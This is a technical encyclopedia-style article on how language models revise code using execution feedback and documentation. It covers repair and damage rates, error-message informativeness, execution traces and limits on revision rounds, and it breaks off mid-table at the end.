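# Self-correction of code by language models using execution feedback and API documentation

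## How the revision loop works and how its effect is measured

In self-correction of code, a language model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the model revises the program based on the result. A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. Because code is text, the same model that answers questions can also write software, though its first attempt often contains mistakes. The revision loop automates what human programmers do about their own mistakes, which is to run the code, look at what went wrong and edit it.

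Most AI programming tools now include some form of revision loop. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann et al., 2026) describes a cycle of generating, validating and repairing code that ends when the program passes validation or the system reaches a preset limit, commonly three or five attempts. The limit is needed because fixing one fault can introduce another, and fixing that one can bring back the first, so the loop might never end. Coding agents, which carry out long tasks by calling tools on their own, run such cycles internally. Despite the loop's popularity, its effect on code quality is hard to measure, because a revision can break a working program as well as fix a broken one, and some common metrics count only the fixes.

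### One program through the loop

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the mean of a list of numbers, and 0 if the list is empty. The model writes a first draft, meaning the program it produces before it has seen any feedback:

```python
import statistics

def average_score(scores):
    return statistics.average(scores)
```

`statistics` is a module that comes with Python. Its API (application programming interface) is the set of functions that other programs can call, including their names, the inputs they take and the results they return. The API has no function called `average`, although the name is plausible.

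The system runs the draft on a test that expects the mean of 2, 4 and 9 to be 5. Python halts with the message `AttributeError: module 'statistics' has no attribute 'average'`. The system then builds a new prompt from the user's request, the faulty draft and the error message, and the model writes a revision that calls `statistics.mean` instead. The revised function returns 5, so the test passes and the loop stops. A round is one cycle of running the program, feeding back the result and writing a revision, so this program took one round.

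The program is still wrong. `statistics.mean` raises an error on an empty list, where the user wanted 0, and nobody ran that case. To find out whether the loop produced a correct program, researchers therefore need two sets of tests. They can give the model the results of visible tests while the loop runs, but they keep hidden tests back for scoring. Here the visible test was also the stopping check, which decides whether the system accepts a program or sends it back for revision. The program passed that check but would have failed a hidden test with an empty list.

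Documentation retrieval might have prevented both faults. A search component finds passages of API documentation and adds them to the model's prompt, either before the first draft or between rounds. The entry for `mean` gives the right name and includes a warning that empty data raises an error. Unlike an error message, which describes one run of one program, documentation describes how the library behaves in general, including in cases the program has not yet encountered.

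Execution feedback is everything that running the program returns. Some of it is very specific, like the `AttributeError` above, which nearly identifies the faulty word. Other feedback is vague. If a program returns 7 where the test expects 5, the failed assertion shows only that the logic is wrong somewhere, and a program that never finishes yields only a timeout. When code draws something, execution feedback can include the image or video produced by the rendering software. This renderer feedback matters because a drawing program can run without any error and still draw the wrong thing.

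Raw error messages often contain little that the model can use, so many systems have a model expand them into a longer explanation of what went wrong. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) makes this the third of four stages: code generation, execution, feedback generation and repair. Because the explanation is model output rather than execution feedback, it can be wrong about the fault, whereas the interpreter's message accurately reports what happened on the run.

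### Where the loop came from

Before 2023, neural systems that repaired code generally needed a model trained specifically for the task. In March and April of that year, three papers showed that prompting an ordinary model could be enough.

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write an output, then criticise and revise it for at most four rounds without running any code. The procedure returned the last version. With GPT-4, it raised the share of programs successfully optimised from 27.3 to 36.0 per cent. Scores on mathematics problems barely changed because in 94 per cent of cases ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good.

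*Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), added code execution to the revision loop. The model writes up to six tests and runs its program against them. If the program fails, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, which stays in the prompt for the next attempt. With this method, GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, rose from 80 to 91 per cent.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents Self-Debug, a method in which the model explains its own code line by line and, where tests exist, also receives their results. The loop ends when the feedback indicates that the program is correct or the model reaches the turn limit. Accuracy rose by up to 12 percentage points on C++-to-Python translation and short Python problems, where tests were available, and by 2 to 3 points on database queries, where the model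 had to judge its own work without tests.

That gap is consistent with a later survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), which concluded that self-correction works well in tasks where reliable feedback comes from outside the model. The survey found no prior work showing that it succeeds in general tasks with feedback from the prompted model itself. Code is a favourable case because outside feedback is easy to get. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) attributes the popularity of self-correction in programming largely to the fact that any compiler or interpreter supplies error messages automatically.

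### Tests, samples and scores

A program usually counts as correct if it passes every test in a set. HumanEval has 164 problems, each with its own tests, but a wrong program can still pass all the tests for a problem. HumanEval+, a stricter version, adds about 764 test cases per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), and so catches many wrong programs that pass the original tests.

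How researchers divide the tests between feedback and scoring matters as much as how many there are. MBPP, another set of short Python problems, comes with three tests per problem. Chen and colleagues put one in the prompt and kept two hidden, so a program could pass the visible test and still fail the evaluation. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, used the same tests to generate the error messages and to score the result. This is a fair way to measure whether a model can act on an error message, but it can't detect a revision that works only on those tests.

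Scores usually take the form of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Sampling matters because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can yield a different program each time. To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n programs for a problem, count the c that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

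averaged over all problems. The fraction is the probability that k programs picked from the n, without putting any back, all fail. With 10 programs of which 3 pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 0.92. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed pass rate of 0.30 and compute $1 - 0.7^5$, which gives 0.83. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced this estimator, shows that the shortcut comes out too low on average.

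A model that writes one draft and revises it four times has written five programs, so comparing its result with pass@1 gives it four extra attempts. Olausson and colleagues therefore count every program. Ten first drafts with one repair each make twenty programs, so the fair comparison is pass@20 without repair.

### Repair and damage

Two rates describe how a revision round changes a set of programs. The repair rate, α, is the probability that one round makes an incorrect program correct, and the damage rate, β, is the probability that one round makes a correct program incorrect. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) defines both rates this way for code that a model revises repeatedly without consulting tests. When the model made one small edit at a time, the measured damage rates were well above the repair rates.

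Let p be the share of programs that are correct before a round. Of these, a fraction 1 − β stays correct. Of the incorrect share, 1 − p, a fraction α becomes correct. The share after the round is therefore

$$p' = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha.$$

Subtracting p gives a change of α − (α + β)p, which is positive only when p is below α/(α + β). Above that value, a round with the same rates does net harm.

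Take 100 programs of which 60 are correct. With α = 0.20 and β = 0.05, one round repairs 8 of the 40 incorrect programs and breaks 3 of the 60 correct ones, leaving 65 correct. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10 it repairs 2 and breaks 6, leaving 56. If the rates stay the same from round to round, the two loops drift apart:

| Share correct after | α = 0.20, β = 0.05 | α = 0.05, β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.60 | 0.60 |
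| 1 round | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 2 rounds | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 3 rounds | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 5 rounds | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The limit is again α/(α + β), the point at which each round breaks as many programs as it repairs. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this result in different notation. With the symbols used here, each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by 1 − α − β, so the loop approaches the same limit whatever the quality of the first drafts.

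A revision loop can therefore make a strong model's results worse, because a better first draft leaves fewer errors to repair and more correct programs to break. If 90 per cent of a model's first drafts are correct, the favourable loop above repairs 2 programs in every 100 and breaks 4.5, so the share of correct programs falls to 0.875. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the break-even condition as α = β × p/(1 − p), where α is the share of incorrect programs repaired, β is the share of correct programs broken, and p is the share of first drafts that are correct. The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 3 when 75 per cent of first drafts are correct and 19 when 95 per cent are. At 95 per cent, a damage rate above 1 in 19 means a net loss even if the round repairs every error.

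The clearest published example of this effect uses reading questions rather than code. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked models to reconsider their answers without new evidence. On 3,270 yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35 per cent of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. But because 89 per cent of its answers were right to begin with, it gained 122 correct answers and lost 159. At those rates, revision breaks even when starting accuracy is about 87 per cent.

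The equation holds exactly for a single round on programs scored before and after, because it only tallies the results. Projecting it over many rounds requires assuming that the rates stay constant and that only the latest version of the program affects the next one. *MarkovScale* (2026), which uses the same two states, calls them a deliberately coarse abstraction. Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from one round and predicted the next several, and their curves closely matched the measured ones on eight sets of tasks, including HumanEval. But their models received only the question again, with no error message. In a loop with execution feedback, the easy faults are probably fixed first, which would leave harder ones and cause α to fall. Many systems also keep earlier attempts in the prompt, so those attempts affect the next version too. The limits in the table are best read as showing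 the direction in which a loop is heading.

Reitich found that a model's α and β change with the task and with the information in the prompt, so a repair rate from one benchmark may not carry over to another.

Training can also change these rates. The loop runs at inference time, when the model is in use and its weights are fixed. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the weights beforehand by training the model further on examples of the desired output, such as faulty programs paired with good repairs. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring rule can account for both rates at once. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), a repair earns a reward only if it makes the failing test pass and breaks none of the tests the program already passed.

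### Why the number of solved problems cannot fall

Most loops stop revising a program once it passes its tests. If those tests are right, correct programs are never revised, so the damage rate has no effect. The share correct after t rounds is then 1 − (1 − α)^t (1 − p), which never falls. Starting from p = 0.60 with α = 0.20, it reaches 0.84 after four rounds.

Reitich illustrates this with results that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 arithmetic word problems correctly. After it reviewed all its answers unaided, the number fell to 183. When the procedure used the answer key to leave correct answers alone, the number rose to 195. The run with the answer key could not spoil any correct answers, so the model must have repaired exactly four wrong ones. For the unaided run, the totals give only the net loss of eight. The model may have spoiled between 8 and 17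 correct answers, because it may also have repaired up to nine wrong ones.

The same reasoning applies to many reports of success with code. Arimbur gave seven models up to five attempts at each problem, stopping once one passed, and reported the cumulative share of problems solved after each round. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval. The sizes of these gains are informative, but the absence of losses is not, because a solved problem stayed counted in every later round. Even if a model had ignored the error messages and written something different each time, its score could not have fallen.

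The cumulative solve rate is the share of problems for which the loop has produced a correct program at any point. The user receives only the final program, so the share of problems whose final program is correct also matters. The two figures agree if the loop stops at the first success and the same tests are used for scoring, but they can move in opposite directions if the loop keeps revising. In the unfavourable loop above, 62 of the 100 problems have had a correct program by the end of round one, but the current program is correct for only 56.

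### Where harm can still enter

If the stopping check is correct, the final program cannot be worse than the first draft on anything the check measures. Revision can therefore do harm only if the check is missing or wrong, if the same budget would have achieved more elsewhere, or if the code worsens in ways the check does not measure.

Shinn and colleagues found that both missing and unreliable tests can undermine revision. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, they removed the tests from their system but kept the rest of the loop. Accuracy fell to 52 per cent, from 60 per cent for a single attempt, because the model kept editing in every round without tests to show when a program already worked. The difference is only four problems, but it comes from the same mechanism that the damage rate describes. On the Python problems of MBPP, the model wrote its own tests, which were unreliable, and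 the full system scored 77.1 per cent against 80.1 per cent for plain GPT-4. Shinn and colleagues attribute the lower score to false passes, since 16.3 per cent of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, against 1.4 per cent on HumanEval.

Accepting wrong first drafts cannot fully explain the drop, because it misses chances to repair them but leaves the score unchanged. The score falls below its starting point only if the loop breaks programs that were correct. A more likely cause is that the model's own tests reject correct programs, which exposes them to harmful revisions. In the reported figures, 59 per cent of the MBPP programs that failed these tests were actually correct.

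Each round of revision uses model calls that could instead go to resampling, which means drawing new, independent programs. A loop can therefore raise the solve rate and still be a worse use of those calls. Olausson and colleagues found several settings in which resampling did as well as revision or better for the same number of programs.

Finally, a program can keep passing its tests while getting worse in other ways. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) points out that functional tests do not measure security, maintainability or readability. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) tracks models as they repeatedly repair infrastructure code, the files that set up servers and networks. In the study's standard setting, security checks that had been passing began to fail 2,639 times during the repairs. A later round restored the check in 36.6 per cent of those cases;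 in the rest, it was still failing when the repairs ended.

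## What error messages let a model fix

How often a round repairs a program depends partly on how much information the error message contains. The message for a syntax error includes its location, and the message for a name error includes the name that Python could not find, but a failed test may show only that the answer is wrong. Three faulty versions of a small function that should count the words with more than `n` letters illustrate the difference.

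This version lacks a colon:

```python
def count_long(words, n)
    return sum(len(w) > n for w in words)
```

If a colon is missing, Python stops before running any of the code and prints `SyntaxError: expected ':'`, with the line number and a marker at the exact spot. This gives the model almost everything it needs to fix the error.

Here the function uses a name that does not exist:

```python
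def count_long(words, n):
    return sum(len(w) > limit for w in words)
```

The message is `NameError: name 'limit' is not defined`, again with a line number. The model still has to work out which name belongs there, but there are few candidates.

The remaining version runs without any complaint:

```python
def count_long(words, n):
    return sum(len(w) >= n for w in words)
```

A test with the words "tea", "milk" and "water" and `n` set to 4 expects a count of 1, since only "water" has more than four letters. The function returns 2, because `>=` also counts "milk". Python then prints `AssertionError` with no explanation. The traceback, which lists the lines that were active when the program stopped, points to the test, not the faulty comparison. A different mistake could have produced the same error.

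Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, put numbers on this gap. If a fault is equally likely to sit in any of 32 lines, locating it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. A bare pass-or-fail verdict supplies at most one bit, and usually far less. Suppose there are 1,000 possible edits, of which one is right, and the model tries one. If the test still fails, 999 candidates remain, and the uncertainty has dropped by about 0.0014 bits. The program's actual output carries at least as much information as the verdict, and a full record of its variables at least as much as the output:

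$$I(L;b) \leq I(L;y) \leq I(L;\tau).$$

Here L is the faulty line, b is the verdict, y is the output, τ is the record of the run, and I measures how much b, y or τ reduces the uncertainty about L. The record determines the output, which determines the verdict, so each step can lose information about L but cannot add any. The inequality limits how much information about L a message can contain, but a model may extract much less.

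Locating a fault is often harder than fixing it. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) cites work by Tyen and colleagues in which models often failed to find errors they could correct once given the location. A failed assertion also does not prove that the program is wrong. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that the fault may instead be in the test, the environment or the reading of the requirement.

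### Repair success by type of error

Arimbur measured the effects of these differences in seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Each model drafted a program for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval and 257 problems from a cleaned-up version of MBPP. If the draft failed, the model had up to four rounds to fix it, and in each round it received the problem, its latest program and the error message. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

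| Model | HumanEval, first draft | After four rounds | Gain (points) | MBPP, first draft | After four rounds | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 76.8 | 9.8 | 55.6 | 71.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 93.3 | 10.4 | 67.7 | 90.7 | 23.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 89.6 | 14.0 | 65.4 | 83.3 | 17.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 93.9 | 6.7 | 72.0 | 92.6 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.7 | 4.9 | 70.8 | 88.3 | 17.5 |
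| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 96.3 | 9.8 | 63.8 | 93.8 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 90.2 | 17.1 | 66.5 | 92.2 | 25.7 |

A model that solves most problems on its first draft has little room to improve, so the share of failed drafts that the loop repaired is more informative than its gain in pass rate. On HumanEval, the seven models together produced 229 failed first drafts, and the loop repaired 119 of them (52 per cent) over all rounds. The first round repaired 78, which gives a repair rate α of 0.34. Over all rounds, Llama 3.1 8B repaired 30 per cent of its failures and Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired 73 per cent.

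Repair rates varied widely by type of error. Over the four rounds, the models repaired about 77 per cent of name errors and 66 per cent of syntax errors, but only about 45 per cent of failed assertions on HumanEval. On MBPP they repaired about 63 per cent of failed assertions. Arimbur attributes the higher rate to MBPP's shorter problems, in which mistakes are easier to see.

*Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) found a similar pattern in much smaller models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The ranges below cover the model combinations McAndrews tested.

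| Error | Arimbur, HumanEval | McAndrews, HumanEval | McAndrews, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name error | 77% | 50–67% | 25–55% |
| Syntax error | 66% | 100% (few cases) | 40% |
| Type error | not given | 33–67% | 22–67% |
| Failed assertion | 45% | 4–24% | 7–35% |

Even a precise error message does not guarantee a repair. In McAndrews's study, every combination failed on seven HumanEval problems, two of which ended in name errors. All the models kept using the same non-existent name, although the traceback identified it each time.

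Wrong outputs made up the largest share of repairs in older studies, even though they are harder to fix, because they were by far the most common fault to begin with. They accounted for 62 per cent of the programs that Chen and colleagues' method fixed in code translation and 69 per cent on MBPP. *Dr. Boot* (2025), which trained models to repair programs, also found that wrong outputs made up the largest portion of the repaired code. For example, if 80 of 100 failed drafts give wrong answers and 20 have name errors, then at Arimbur's rates a model would fix 36 of the wrong answers and 15 of the name errors.

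Failed assertions make up an even larger share of the failures that remain after self-correction. Adnan and Kuhn gave four Qwen2.5 models up to five rounds per problem. Failed assertions then accounted for 79 per cent of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks built around library calls. They accounted for 93 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, and all 40 on HumanEval.

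### How much of the gain is really repair

Arimbur's scores count programs that went from failing to passing. In some cases the model probably had no fault in its code to find.

Before a system can run a program, it has to extract the code from the model's reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies contained long stretches of reasoning, which sometimes interfered with this step. This made its first score on HumanEval too low, 13 points below that of the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its gain of 17.1 points, the largest on HumanEval, is partly a recovery from extraction errors. An extra run with Qwen3 shows that such gains can be misleading. Turning on its reasoning mode lowered the model's first score from 87.8 to 75.0 per cent, because reasoning text ended up in the programs and caused syntax errors. Its gain rose from 4.9 to 14.0 points, but its final score fell from 92.7 to 89.0 per cent. The 66 per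 cent for syntax errors may therefore include programs whose only fault was that they contained reasoning text.

Arimbur also tried four of the models on 50 LiveCodeBench problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none with its first drafts and eight after revision, a gain of 16 percentage points. Arimbur attributes the zero to both the problems' difficulty and their format, which requires a program to read its input from a text stream and print the answer. The format probably mattered more, since Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model, solved five problems with its first drafts.

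Something similar may inflate the gains on MBPP. The first prompt held only a function signature and a short description, so the model could learn details from a failed test that the task had left open, such as the exact form of the output. Chen and colleagues included one test in the prompt from the start. Feedback from that test raised MBPP scores by 4.6 to 8.0 points, compared with 16 to 30 in Arimbur's study. Even with the test in the prompt, more than a tenth of the faulty first drafts needed only a different order of arguments or matching types. The two studies used different models and selections of problems, so the gap between their gains does not measure the effect, but it is in the expected direction.

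Arimbur's study used the same tests to produce the error messages and to score the revisions, so a revision that hard-coded the expected answer would also count as a repair.

The scores are also noisy. Arimbur ran each setting once with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most likely next word. This should give the same program every time, but in three runs with an identical first prompt, Llama 3.3 70B's first drafts scored 81.1, 82.9 and 84.1 per cent, perhaps because the hosting service did not always run the model in the same way. McAndrews repeated each main setting five times and found that the single-run scores had been five to eight problems too high on HumanEval. Feedback still helped in the repeated runs. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved an average of 76.6 of the 164 problems without feedback and 94.0 with it, with standard deviations below four problems.

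### Error message or second chance?

Models can achieve some of the gain without error messages. Arimbur had four models write five independent programs per HumanEval problem, without feedback and with more random word choice. Llama 3.3 70B's first drafts had solved 82.9 per cent of the problems. It solved 90.9 per cent with five independent attempts and 93.3 per cent with the revision loop, so extra attempts alone could provide roughly three quarters of its gain. Qwen3 scored 92.7 per cent with either method. Scout did better with feedback (89.6 against 86.0 per cent), and Llama 3.1 8B did worse (76.8 against 79.9 per cent).

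*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the message by giving five models the same 572 faulty Python functions and changing only the feedback, allowing one round of repair. The models repaired 57.9 per cent of the functions when given the output of the failed tests, and 53.1 per cent when told only that the code was wrong and needed fixing. With reports from a static analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it, they repaired only 49.2 per cent. Such a report can list real defects unrelated to the failure. In one example, the analyser flagged unused arguments, and the model's revision left the actual error in place.

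*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the experiment on 394 Python tasks. Test output beat the bare request by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and by 4.1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For GPT-4o, the whole advantage came from functions taken from real projects, where it scored 42.1 per cent with test output and 35.7 per cent with the bare request. On HumanEval, it did slightly better with the bare request.

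They then tested GPT-4o-mini on 50 Java functions with planted logical faults. It repaired 41 with test output and 43 with the bare request, not a significant difference. The Java tests only checked whether a condition was true, so their failure messages showed little more than that the test had failed. Of 50 faults that stopped the code from compiling, the model repaired 47 with the compiler's message and 46 with the bare request. The compiler's messages were precise, but nearly all of these faults were syntax errors, which a model can see in the code without them.

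These comparisons suggest that error messages explain only part of the ranking by error type. Name and syntax errors come with better messages, but they are also easier to fix, so part of their high repair rate would remain even if the model never saw the message. A message should help most when it contains information missing from both the code and the task description. However, most of the faults in both studies were planted in correct programs by fixed rules or by a language model. They may be easier to spot than the mistakes a model makes on its own, which would make repair without error messages look more effective than it is.

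### Wording the repair prompt

The instruction sent with an error message may matter as much as the message. Arimbur compared three versions of the instruction on HumanEval, with two rounds each. The minimal prompt gave the error and asked for a corrected function. The explain-first prompt asked for one or two sentences about the bug before the code. The step-by-step prompt asked what the error shows, what its root cause is and how to fix it. The table gives the gain over the first draft in percentage points.

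| Model | Minimal | Explain first | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | 10.4 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | not completed | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.3 |

For Llama 3.3 70B, the step-by-step prompt repaired 20 of 26 failed drafts, while the minimal prompt repaired 11 of 31. The size of this effect is uncertain because results with the minimal prompt varied between runs. In the main experiment, the same model and prompt had repaired 13 of 28 drafts after two rounds, for a score of 90.9 per cent, compared with 87.8 per cent in this test. That is a difference of five problems between supposedly identical runs, more than half of the step-by-step prompt's nine-problem advantage. The three prompts rank in the same order for every model, which is some evidence that the effect is real.

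Other results are less favourable. On the Java faults, Lalonde and colleagues counted 42 repairs with a step-by-step prompt and 43 with the standard one, and each step-by-step repair cost 2.4 times as much. The standard prompt had already repaired 86 per cent of the faults, which left little to gain. In their Python experiment the step-by-step prompt scored 53.7 per cent and the standard one 49.5, but the original study found no difference. Asking for an analysis before the fix is cheap enough to try on a model that doesn't already reason before it answers, though nobody has shown that it reliably adds five percentage points.

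### Inputs and outputs

If a failed assertion gives too little information, the obvious fix is to add more, starting with the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. For `count_long`, the message would show that the function returned 2 for those three words when the test expected 1. The model could then infer that "milk" caused the failure.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested whether such facts help more than other extra text does. The study used three small code models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 290 cases in which eight earlier samples had all failed. In every condition the model got four new attempts, and hidden tests checked whether any of them was correct.

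| What the model received besides the task | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic advice in the same format | 11 |
| Its failed program and up to six failed tests with their values | 26 |
| Nothing | 26 |

The values clearly helped a model that was looking at its own failed program, but they only made up for the harm done by showing the program without them. A model that started again from the task alone did equally well. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the advantage of real values over generic advice reversed, so the result needs repeating. The result also comes from very small models working on problems they had already failed eight times.

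In 2023, Chen and colleagues compared several grades of feedback and found that larger models benefited more from seeing the values in test results. In the simplest version, the model received only a verdict of pass or fail. Adding the results of the failed tests raised accuracy by a further 1.1 to 7.9 points on translation from C++ to Python and by 1.2 to 1.8 points on MBPP. GPT-4 gained most from these details, with its translation accuracy rising from 77.3 per cent without feedback to 80.9 with the verdict and 88.8 with the test results.

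### Execution traces

An execution trace also records what happened inside the program. Without one, a model that wants to find a logical fault has to simulate the run without seeing its values, and small errors add up. Adnan and Kuhn give the example of a model that gets each step right with probability 0.98. Over 50 steps, it has a 36 per cent chance of making no mistake. With a trace, the model can look up the values instead of simulating the run.

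*Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024) introduced LDB, an early system of this kind modelled on the way programmers use breakpoints. LDB splits a program into basic blocks, which are stretches of code that run from beginning to end without branching. It runs a visible test that the program failed and records the variables after each block. The model then judges each block against the task description, and these judgements go into the prompt for the revision. With GPT-3.5, LDB raised the score on HumanEval from 73.8 to 82.9 per cent. Self-Debug, which had the model explain or imagine the run, reached 81.1 per cent in the better of its two versions. LDB beat Self-Debug by 0.2 to 1.8 points across three models and three sets of tasks. Recording variables by block worked better than recording them by line or by function.

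Adnan and Kuhn used a simpler format and a harder test. Their system writes the values into the program as comments, next to the lines that produced them. If `count_long` used an explicit loop, the comments would show the count going up at "milk". They took 1,014 BigCodeBench cases in which an ordinary repair loop had ended in a failed assertion after five rounds, and ran the repair loop again with traces, which solved 299 cases, or 29.5 per cent. (The abstract gives 26.7 per cent, but the counts for the four models add up to 299.) Writing six fresh programs per case without any feedback solved 227.

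The advantage of traces over fresh programs was greater for larger models. Fresh programs solved 26 per cent of the cases that the 7-billion-parameter model had failed, but only 16 per cent of those that the 72-billion-parameter model had failed. The share solved with traces stayed between 27 and 32 per cent. Traces also cut the share of unchanged resubmissions from 28 to 8 per cent.

More detail did not always help. A trace of the first failed test solved 299 cases, while traces of all failed tests solved 261 and used more tokens. On the competition problems of LiveCodeBench, repairing programs with traces solved 22 of 449 cases, while generating fresh programs solved 29. Hidden tests explain part of this result, because a model cannot get a trace from a test whose input it may not see. But traces barely helped on the visible tests either, where 28.5 per cent of cases passed with traces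 and 27.8 per cent passed with the ordinary loop. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that programs for such problems usually fail because the algorithm is wrong, in which case the trace shows the program doing what the model intended.

That explanation is plausible, although they did not classify the faults to check it. The good result also needs some caution because all BigCodeBench tests were visible, so the tests that produced the traces also determined which programs were correct. They ran each setting once, with models from a single family. On all of BigCodeBench, the score was 78.4 per cent with traces and 76.8 per cent with fresh programs.

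### The model's own explanation

A model can also generate feedback by explaining its own code, as in Self-Debug. Another version of that method asks the model to write out the steps of a run, which Chen and colleagues call a trace, though the model makes up the values. When the model already had test results, adding explanations changed accuracy by −0.2 to +2.0 points across four models and two sets of tasks, while adding imagined traces changed it by −3.7 to +1.4 points. Explain-first prompts produced larger gains in Arimbur's study, which suggests that newer models may benefit more from explaining, if those gains hold up in repeated runs.

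An explanation adds no new facts about the run, so it helps only if the model reads the code correctly. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write repair advice for the other models. Its advice led to repairs in 62.9 per cent of cases when it could see the correct solution and 48.8 per cent when it could not, which was fewer than when the models were simply asked to fix the code.

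## How many rounds to run, and when to start afresh

After a failed repair, a system can revise the program again, discard it and write a new draft, or give up. Most tools set a fixed limit on the number of rounds, and their designers rarely give evidence for it. Kiecker and colleagues tested the usual limits by letting existing tools run for up to ten rounds.

The experiment covered four published tools, one of them in two versions, and a plain chat baseline. Each of these six set-ups ran with three inexpensive models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the average relative increase in completed tasks over the previous round, so a rise from 40 to 44 per cent of tasks counts as 10 per cent. The last column compounds these increases to estimate how much of the ten-round gain was achieved by round three.

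| Set-up | Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Largest in rounds 6–10 | Gain reached by round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Writing tests | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 77% |
| INTERVENOR | Writing code | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 67% |
| CASCADE | Writing tests | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 94% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | Writing code | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 91% |
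| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests withheld at first | Writing code | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 97% |
| LDB | Translating code | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 96% |

By round four, every set-up had reached at least 81 per cent of the gain it made over ten rounds. INTERVENOR was the slowest, but all ten rounds raised its completion rate by only about 15 per cent.

The shape of the curve depended more on the tool than on the model. In code translation, Qwen3.5 completed about 30 per cent of tasks on the first draft and Gemma 4 about 85 per cent, yet both levelled off at roughly the same point. Kiecker and colleagues did not repeat every run, and they warn that larger models may need fewer rounds.

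### When the first round supplies the specification

The 871 per cent increase comes from the version of OpenCodeInterpreter that left the tests out of the first prompt. That is a 9.7-fold rise in the completion rate, so very few first drafts can have passed. With the tests in the first prompt, the same tool gained only 4.6 per cent in round one. In later rounds the two versions behaved almost identically.

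The models probably weren't so much better at fixing faults in one version than in the other. The tasks came from MBPP, whose short descriptions often leave details open. For example, a model asked for a function that finds the elements two lists share may write a correct one called `shared_elements`, but if the tests call `common_items`, they all fail with a name error. The error message then supplies the name, and the model "repairs" the code by using it. Kiecker and colleagues do not break the failures down by cause, so names are only a likely example of what the descriptions left out.

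A large gain in round one can therefore be a sign that the first prompt was incomplete. If the tests are available, including them in that prompt gives the model the same information without using a round.

### Why later rounds repair less

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, found that gains also came early with stronger models. It tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four sets of problems in Python and Java. The first repair attempt brought 53 per cent of the total gain, measured by the fraction of tests passed. After that attempt, programs that eventually recovered were 46 percentage points ahead of the others.

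Whether revision fixed a failed draft depended mostly on the task. A failed draft was 36 times more likely to be fixed if another first draft for the same task had passed than if all of them had failed. This weakens the case for revision, because a system that generates several first drafts already has a working program for the tasks where revision succeeds most often.

Gains fade partly because the easy faults are repaired first, so each round works on a harder set of programs than the one before. Suppose 100 drafts fail. Half have an easy fault, which each round repairs with probability 0.6, and half have a hard one, which each round repairs with probability 0.05.

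| Round | Easy faults at start | Hard faults at start | Programs repaired | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
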